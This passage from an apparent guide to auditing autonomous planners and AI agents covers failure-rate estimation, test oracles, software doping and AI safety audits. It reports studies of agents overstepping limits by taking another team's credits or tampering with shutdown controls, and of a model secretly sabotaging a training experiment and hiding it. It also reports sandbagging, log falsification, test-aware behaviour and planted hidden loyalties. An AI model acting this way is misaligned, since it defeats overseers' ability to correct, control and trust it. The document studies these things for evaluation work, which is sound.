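The auditor can then test mostly on ice, where failures are common, and still estimate the failure rate for a whole year. But this works only for conditions the auditor has thought of and can count.

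The runs also have to be independent. If a planner always makes the same choice in a given scenario, running that scenario 300 times provides only one independent result.

### Mapping where failures occur

An operator who knows that a planner fails on 6% of winter trips still needs to know under which conditions it fails to decide when to keep the vans at the depot. Engineers call the conditions under which a system works reliably its *operational design domain*. In *AutoODD*, Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) built a program that maps this domain for a black-box system. They tried it on vision systems rather than planners, but the method needs only a pass or fail result for each test.

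A language model selects a combination of conditions, such as fog at twilight over mountains, and the program tests the system on a matching image. It then updates a statistical model that estimates how likely failure is under each condition and how uncertain that estimate is. The statistical model places conditions with similar descriptions close together, so a failure under one also raises the estimate for those near it. In a fixed share of steps, such as one in ten, the statistical model selects the next test instead of the language model.

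In one experiment, researchers trained neural networks to recognise the 100 combinations of ten handwritten digits and ten colours. They left every 7 out of one network's training data, every cyan digit out of another's, and ten random combinations out of a third's. If each network fails on exactly the combinations missing from its training data, all three have a failure rate of 10%, but the maps of their failures look quite different. AutoODD found the failures much faster when they shared a digit or colour than when they were random. This may be partly because it keeps a separate estimate for each category, which suits "fails on cyan" better than "fails on an orange 3".

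The other experiment used AirTrack, a system that detects nearby aircraft in camera images. Time of day, cloud, background, season and weather gave 1,440 combinations. When the language model chose every test itself, the program finished sooner but found far fewer failures. Martin and colleagues warn that without the overrides, the program can miss failures far from those it has already found. The map of AirTrack's failures also depends on GPT-4o, which generated the scenes, so some failures may be due to oddities in the generated images rather than to the weather.

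The program does not test conditions in proportion to how often they occur. To get a failure rate from a map like this, someone has to weight the result for each condition by the share of flights that take place in it, as in the icy roads example.

### Deciding whether a failure was avoidable

Every test needs a *test oracle*, a rule or procedure for deciding whether the observed behaviour counts as a failure. "The car must not collide with anything" is easy to check, but under this rule a stationary car fails when another driver hits it from behind. If a delivery planner spends $115 on a route with a budget of $100, the auditor would want to know whether a cheaper route existed.

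König and colleagues dealt with this problem when they applied model checking to a highway planner that Bosch and Cariad were developing. They counted only "blamable" crashes, in which the planner's car runs into a car ahead of it. The simulated traffic could behave rudely, but the planner's car always had to be able to avoid a collision by staying in its lane and braking at once, at up to 8 m/s².

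One crash that König and colleagues found occurred because the planner tracked only the nearest car ahead. That car pulled out and sped up while the one beyond it braked hard. The planner treated the road as clearing and accelerated into the braking car. In another crash, the planner's car and a second car moved into the same lane from opposite sides. König and colleagues concede that the second car could arguably have avoided this crash as well, so even a careful oracle does not settle every dispute about blame.

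#### Comparing the agent with a reference planner

*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a program that automatically checks whether an agent could have succeeded at a task. AIProbe generates varied tasks and uses a separate planner to look for a safe solution to each in the simulator. If this reference planner succeeds and the agent fails, AIProbe records an agent error. If the reference planner finds no solution, AIProbe attributes the failure to the environment.

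In one test, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on lava. Of 10,000 generated tasks, an average of 6,815 had no safe path. The agent solved all of the remaining 3,185, so an auditor who counted every unfinished task as a failure would have wrongly reported a failure rate of 68%. When the researchers removed lava from the agent's model of the world, the agent failed on 2,138 of the solvable tasks.

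The researchers also asked GPT-4o to write 10,000 tasks on which the agent would probably fail. The sound agent failed on 8,793 of them. Since it had previously made no mistakes on solvable tasks, most of GPT-4o's tasks were presumably impossible. A test generator rewarded for causing failures can be expected to produce impossible tasks.

AIProbe's results are only as reliable as its reference planner. In the game *Flappy Bird*, the planner's search ran out of time on about 7,700 of 10,000 tasks, and it cannot handle actions with random results. Failing to find a solution also does not prove that none exists. With half an hour per *Flappy Bird* task, AIProbe's search classified 817 tasks as impossible, while a plain breadth-first search classified only 20 as impossible and timed out on 8,569. If some of the 817 had solutions, AIProbe would not have counted failures on those tasks as the agent's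 fault, even though the tasks were solvable.

AIProbe looks for agent errors only in solvable tasks, but an agent can also behave badly when a task is impossible. If no route costs less than $100, the delivery planner should report this instead of spending $115. A test oracle should therefore record separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it broke a rule.

#### Comparing related scenarios

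In a *metamorphic test*, the auditor changes a scenario in a way that should have a predictable effect on the result, and checks whether it does. This requires no reference solution. Suppose a delivery planner finds a route that costs $84. The auditor adds a road to the map and changes nothing else, and the planner now returns a route that costs $91. The $84 route is still available, so the auditor can conclude that the planner has made a mistake without knowing the cheapest route on either map.

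Passing such a test is weak evidence, because a planner that ignores the new road and returns the same $84 route will pass even if the road makes a $60 route possible.

Rule R4 requires identical offers for identical claims, so another test of this type is to change the customer's name and check that the offer stays the same. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *EconEvals*. They had six language models choose between $100 now and a larger sum later on behalf of users with 36 different names. Differences between models explained 97.9% of the variation in the results, and the names had no significant effect overall. But a closer analysis found a gender bias in one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, that had been hidden by pooling the six models.

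### When more planning makes the plan worse

Some planners learn a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the result of each action, and search for actions with good predicted results. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, found that a longer search can replace a plan that works with one that is better only according to the model.

They studied a widely used search procedure called the cross-entropy method. It samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. The researchers ran the current plan in a simulator after every round. On 148 problems that required moving through a door in a wall, the results were:

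| Rounds of search | Problems that the current plan solves |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

Meanwhile, the world model predicted that the plans kept getting closer to the goal. Within the first 30 rounds, the planner had found a working plan for 122 of the problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of these. A sequence of actions can score well because it is good or because the model is wrong about it, and a longer search finds more sequences that score well because of model error.

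This happened in more than one system. In 7 of 13 combinations of world model, task and search procedure, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

An auditor can't detect these failures from the planner's confidence. On the door task, the predicted result distinguished failing plans from working ones with an AUROC of 0.51, where guessing gives 0.5. Tian and colleagues therefore added what they call a round-trip check. A second, small network infers which actions would lead from each predicted state to the next. If these do not match the planned actions, the plan gets a penalty. With this check, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%.

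Auditors should therefore test such a planner with the amount of search it will use in operation, since results from a shorter search may be too favourable. A long search for failures can similarly mislead auditors by finding flaws in the simulator instead of the planner. König and colleagues guarded against this by using the complete driving software to replay the crashes they found.

### Shortcuts, resources and shutdown

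Scenario audits of language models often test whether a model will break a rule when doing so helps with its task. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko studied actions useful for many different goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. They built seven office-like tasks on a computer system, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent can cover a budget shortfall by taking credits from another team without approval. In another, it can keep its machine running by tampering with the controls due to shut it down.

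Each task came in eight versions, and each of ten models attempted every version three times, for 168 samples per model and 1,680 in total. A program checked the system's final state to determine whether the agent had used the shortcut. Agents used it in 86 samples (5.1%), including two that the researchers added after manual review. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86.

Comparing the versions gives some idea of the causes:

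| Change to the scenario | Change in the rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|
| The official procedure no longer works | +15.7 percentage points |
| The policy permits the shortcut instead of forbidding it | +6.2 |
| The policy is vague instead of clear | +4.8 |
| A permitted shortcut no longer helps with the task | −7.6 |

Telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. The agents typically tried the official procedure first and took the shortcut when that failed. When the procedure was blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. AIProbe would set aside this kind of scenario as impossible, at least if its reference planner had to obey the policy.

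In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the two Gemini models used a shortcut in 13 of 18 samples when the official procedure was blocked. Giving them an approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did a reminder of the policy. Offering an honest alternative had a similar effect in the experiment with the simulated bank employee.

Not all of the 86 cases behind the 5.1% were violations, because the policy allowed the shortcut in two of the eight versions. The researchers also chose the seven tasks and gave every version equal weight, so the rate could be different in a real office, which may rarely block an official procedure.

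Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 used no shortcuts in 168 samples each. By the rule of three, the upper limit on their true rates is about 1.8% if the samples are independent. But the samples were three attempts at each of 56 scenarios, and if attempts at the same scenario always turn out alike, the limit is about 5%. Scenarios with a blocked procedure matter most, and each model had only 21 samples of these, so its true rate there could be as high as 13%. None of these limits applies to ordinary use, because the scenarios weren't drawn from it.

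### Failure rates from searched scenarios

The difference between finding failures and estimating how often they occur matters especially when auditors search for alarming behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a report on Anthropic's alignment blog, describes one scenario in which a model works as a research agent at an AI company. The team plans to train away a model's ability to report on its own internal states. The agent has objected, and the project lead has overruled it.

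Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11 of those. In one run, it replaced a data file with zeros, so the training appeared to succeed but did not remove anything. Most of the 11 other models interfered openly in at least some runs. Only one of them, Kimi K2.6, interfered covertly, in one of its 20 runs.

It would be wrong to conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotages 55% of experiments. The frequency of such sabotage in real use is

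share of sessions that resemble the scenario × share of those in which the model commits sabotage

If one session in 100,000 resembled this scenario, a rate of 55% would mean 5.5 cases per million sessions. The audit estimates only the rate within the scenario, and with 20 runs the plausible range is about 34% to 74%. How often sessions resemble the scenario is unknown.

Comparisons between models are also uncertain. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by trying versions of it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody looked for the version that would affect it. The researchers describe their rates as rough and say that 20 runs are too few to rank models. The audit does show that the behaviour is possible and recurs, which is enough reason to build a safeguard against it.

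### Scoring trade-offs without a right answer

Some tendencies are not failures at all. An agent that assigns work can favour efficiency or equal pay, and reasonable employers differ on which they prefer. Fish and colleagues measure such tendencies with what they call *litmus tests*, which give each model three scores:

- The **litmus score** records how the model trades one goal against another.
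- The **competency score** records how well it does when it has only one goal, since a model that can't achieve either goal is not really choosing between them.
- The **reliability score** records how consistent its choices are.

For example, a model might choose between $100 now and a larger sum in a year. If it takes the $100 over $109 but waits for $111, it switches at about $110. Its litmus score is the interest rate at which $100 now and $110 in a year are worth the same. With continuous compounding, 100·eʳ = 110, so r = ln 1.1, or about 9.5%.

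In another test, the model assigns four workers to tasks over 30 rounds. Giving the largest tasks to the most productive workers raises the company's revenue but makes pay less equal, because workers with larger tasks earn more. Equal pay costs the company about 30% of the maximum revenue. A score of 0 means a full preference for equality, and 1 means a full preference for revenue. The reliability score is 1 minus the standard deviation over 18 runs.

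Of the 16 models tested, all but Gemini 1.5 Pro had competency scores of at least 0.90. Twelve had reliability scores of at least 0.80 on the work-assignment test, but some of the less reliable models were highly competent. Every run of Claude 4.1 Opus scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. If half of its runs scored 0.3 and half scored 0.9, its average would be 0.6, which would lead an employer to expect a compromise that appeared in none of its schedules.

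Fish and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that the scores reflect more than behaviour on a single artificial task. Developers whose models favoured equal pay also tended to have models that American survey respondents rated as leaning more towards the Democratic Party. The comparison covers only a handful of developers, with models from 2024 and 2025.

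## Whether behaviour under test carries over to use

An auditor who tests a planner usually wants to predict how it will behave in use. The prediction depends on three premises:

1. The planner behaved well in the test scenarios.
2. Use will resemble the scenarios.
3. The planner does not tell the scenarios apart from use and behave differently in them.

The test results support only the first premise. The second was false in the icy roads example, where the auditor tested only in summer. The third can be false even if the scenarios match real use in every respect the auditor considered, because the planner may respond to a difference the auditor overlooked.

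### Cars that recognised the test

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with a *defeat device*, software that recognised official emissions tests. The cars cleaned their exhaust properly during a test but released far more nitrogen oxides on the road. Several other manufacturers used such devices. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, blame the test procedure. The European Union checked every new model with a single, precisely defined speed profile, driven on rollers in a laboratory. Engineers could easily program a car to recognise that profile and switch off the cleaning the rest of the time.

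D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017), in *Is your software on dope?*, call software "doped" if it departs from its main purpose because the manufacturer wants it to, and "clean" otherwise. Under the simplest formal definition, a program is clean if equivalent standard inputs always lead to the same output. A printer that rejects another company's compatible ink cartridge is not clean by this definition. The diesel cars are, because their only standard input is the official test. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) gives an example of a program that is clean by this definition even though its programmers designed it to break the rules when nobody is checking.

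A stronger definition, *robust cleanness*, also covers inputs that are close to the standard ones. It needs a "contract" that specifies the standard inputs, a way to measure the distance between two inputs and between two outputs, and a threshold for each distance. Write P(i) for the output of program P on input i. If P always responds in the same way to the same input, it is robustly clean when, for every standard input i and every other input i′,

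d_in(i, i′) ≤ κ_in implies d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ κ_out

Suppose a car emits 70 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the official test. The contract covers drives that stay within 15 km/h of the test's speed at every moment, and allows emissions to differ from the test result by up to 100 milligrams per kilometre. If the car emits 600 milligrams per kilometre on such a drive, it breaks the contract, and the tester doesn't need to know how the software recognised the official test.

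Real engines don't emit the same amount every time. The full definition therefore requires every possible output on one drive to have a close match among the possible outputs on the other. This rule has the form "for every run there is another run", and black-box observation generally cannot show whether such a rule holds. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, deal with this by using the behaviour recorded in the official test to construct the most permissive model that satisfies the contract. They then derive test drives that check whether a car does anything this model rules out, and ran such drives with a real car on a laboratory test bench. The 2023 paper adds a guided search for the variations most likely to reveal a violation.

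Harder acceleration increases emissions even in cars that don't cheat, so a strict output threshold would fail them, while a loose one could hide mild cheating. Robust cleanness also sets no limit on emissions once a drive goes beyond the input threshold, so in the example, a device that activated only at a deviation of 20 km/h would go undetected. Biewer and colleagues therefore also use a version with no cut-off, in which the permitted difference in output depends on the difference in input. They apply it to a hypothetical university's scores for doctoral applicants, where a monitor flags an applicant whose score differs too much from those of similar applicants.

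Changing the speed profile helps only if the software detects the test by its speed profile. The steering wheel doesn't turn when a car is on rollers, for instance, and software that checks for this would detect the modified test too. The tester has to vary every cue the software might be using, which may mean testing outside the laboratory.

Doping tests are harder to apply to a language model because nobody has a good measure of distance between messages. "Please cancel B" and "Please don't cancel B" differ by one word but require opposite actions. The auditor can still use metamorphic tests, such as changing the customer's name. A language model can also learn to recognise tests without any instruction to do so, unlike the cars, which somebody programmed to recognise the test.

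### Models that suspect a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests AI models before release. In December 2026, it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The figure appears in 凤凰网's Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

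The model may have considered the possibility and rejected it, so the 96% does not show how often it believed it was in a test. Nor does it show whether the suspicion changed what the model did. Even if it did, the effect on the audit would depend on how often the model has the same suspicion in real use. Suppose the airline's agent skips the check required by R1 in 1% of the chats it takes for tests and in 10% of those it takes for real:

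| | Chats the agent takes for tests | Chats with a skipped check |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | 96% | 1.4% |
| Use, if the agent rarely suspects a test | 5% | 9.6% |
| Use, if the agent suspects a test just as often | 96% | 1.4% |

In the second row, the audit underestimates the problem by a factor of seven. In the third, it is accurate, even though the agent almost always thinks it is in a test. It would also be accurate if the agent skipped the check equally often in both kinds of chat. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this consistency *evaluation invariance* and distinguishes it from *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise a test. The third premise requires only that the model lack awareness or have invariance.

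Anthropic's own tests provide some evidence that awareness of being tested affects what Mythos 5.2 does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states looked for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test and that this had affected a choice it made. According to cheema, a judge found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

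The direction is not obvious. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied reasoning about grading or oversight that the scenario itself does not mention. They call this *metagaming*. They examined OpenAI's o3 model at a late stage of its training and again at release, with these results in two of the tests:

| Test | Metagaming, late in training | At release | Misbehaviour, late in training | At release |
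|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model deliberately underperform to avoid restrictions? | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Will the model falsify a log to avoid penalties? | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

In both tests, metagaming and misbehaviour rose or fell together, so more reasoning about oversight did not mean better behaviour. The second row shows an apparent improvement, though Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight or only stopped writing it down. The same uncertainty applies to any count of suspicions based on a model's written reasoning.

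Lynch and colleagues compared runs of the same scenario in which Gemini 3.1 Pro did and did not mention that it might be in a test. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned this and in 4 of the other 8. This sample is too small to show a difference. Even a large sample would not establish the cause of any difference, because something in a run might prompt both the suspicion and the sabotage. An auditor could get better evidence by randomly adding or removing signs of a test while keeping the rest of the scenario the same.

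A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Internet access was on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

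Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think it is in a simulation.

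A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a stronger reason to doubt good results than bad ones. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test might behave worse when it doesn't. But one that behaves badly because it thinks nothing is real may do the same in use, where it could mistake a real situation for a test.

### Searching for planted behaviours

Auditors' ability to find hidden tendencies is hard to measure because nobody knows which tendencies an ordinary model has. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore planted the behaviours. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then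 used one of two methods to train each version not to confess when questioned. The combinations gave 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one additional set of tools. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

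| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Type of access | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | Black-box | About 35% |
| The same, with a second AI model generating varied prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with varied prompts from a second AI model | Black-box | 58.0% |
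| Adjusting internal states to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

Other white-box tools did better than the one in the last row. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. The best black-box tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits of the document-trained models, but its advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared on models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession. An auditor of a real model doesn't know which of these cases applies.

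Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested separately but did not always help the agent, because it used them too little, could not pick out the relevant results or drew the wrong conclusion. The 22.3% for the honesty tool therefore partly reflects how this small investigator model used it. A more capable investigator might get more out of the white-box tools.

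The success rates do not measure how often an audit would pass a bad model or flag a good one. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the agent always made ten guesses, so it never had to decide whether there was anything to find. The best tool also needs more access than an ordinary customer has, because it bypasses the chat format to have the model continue plain text, which many commercial services don't allow.

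### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to do more than question a model and read its answers. With access to the model's internals, auditors can search more effectively for inputs that cause failures, study how the model produces its answers and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. With the developer's documentation, training data and internal test results, they can work out where to look for problems.

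The argument for giving auditors access to a model's internals is stronger if the model may recognise tests, because asking more questions of a kind it recognises provides little new evidence about use. Internal access might reveal a suspicion that the model doesn't write down, as in Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2. *AuditBench* weakens the argument somewhat, since its best tools did not need the internals. But an auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box method, so the results are a reason not to rely on current white-box tools alone, rather than a reason to refuse access.

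#### Replaying real conversations

Alternatively, a test can be built from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next response. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these responses and used the rates as predictions, which they checked by repeating the measurements on real traffic after the new model's release.

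Replayed conversations contain few signs of a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of the replayed ones and 5.38% of the real ones as tests. It also labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from six groups of traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious cues such as an exam-style question. These results don't show that a model would consider whether it is being tested without being asked.

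The predictions were useful but uneven. When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts did so in 7. Half of all predicted rates were within a factor of 1.5 of the real ones, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The worst prediction was for a model that used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2.

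The airline could replay last month's chats before switching to a new model. An agent's tools make this harder, because a replayed cancellation must not cancel a real reservation. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses in coding tasks. When the simulating model had access to the original run, the code at that time and records of past tool calls, a model comparing real and simulated runs picked the simulated one as real in 49.5% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

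But the earlier part of each replayed chat still comes from the old agent. If the old agent had already checked reservation B, the replay cannot show whether the new one would have skipped the check. To find out, the airline would have to restart those chats from the customer's first request and simulate the customer's replies.

Replay also misses rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Replay shows only how a model responds to past requests, but customers may ask a more capable agent for different things.

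Replay requires recorded conversations, and outside auditors rarely have access to a company's. Williams and colleagues tried using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check, at least for ordinary chats with OpenAI's models.

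#### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, a monitor can observe its behaviour there directly. Williams and colleagues found the error in the prediction about the browser by repeating their measurements after release. But some harm may happen before anyone detects a problem.

A model may also behave differently when it believes that nobody is watching. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT responses and about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations. If a model behaves well only because it expects a monitor, its good record in monitored chats is weak evidence of how it will behave in unmonitored ones. The airline can avoid this problem by monitoring every chat.

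#### Opening the records

A model's training records can reveal things that its answers do not. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that black-box audits largely missed a planted behaviour that appeared only under narrow conditions, while inspecting the training data revealed it.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access, since records can contain customers' private messages and leaked weights can't be recalled. Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as secure facilities where auditors can work without taking anything away. They also recommend that auditors disclose what access they had, so readers can judge the results.

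An example is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers, from the evaluation organisation METR, state that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text. But they could assess only the evidence Anthropic had chosen to put in its report.
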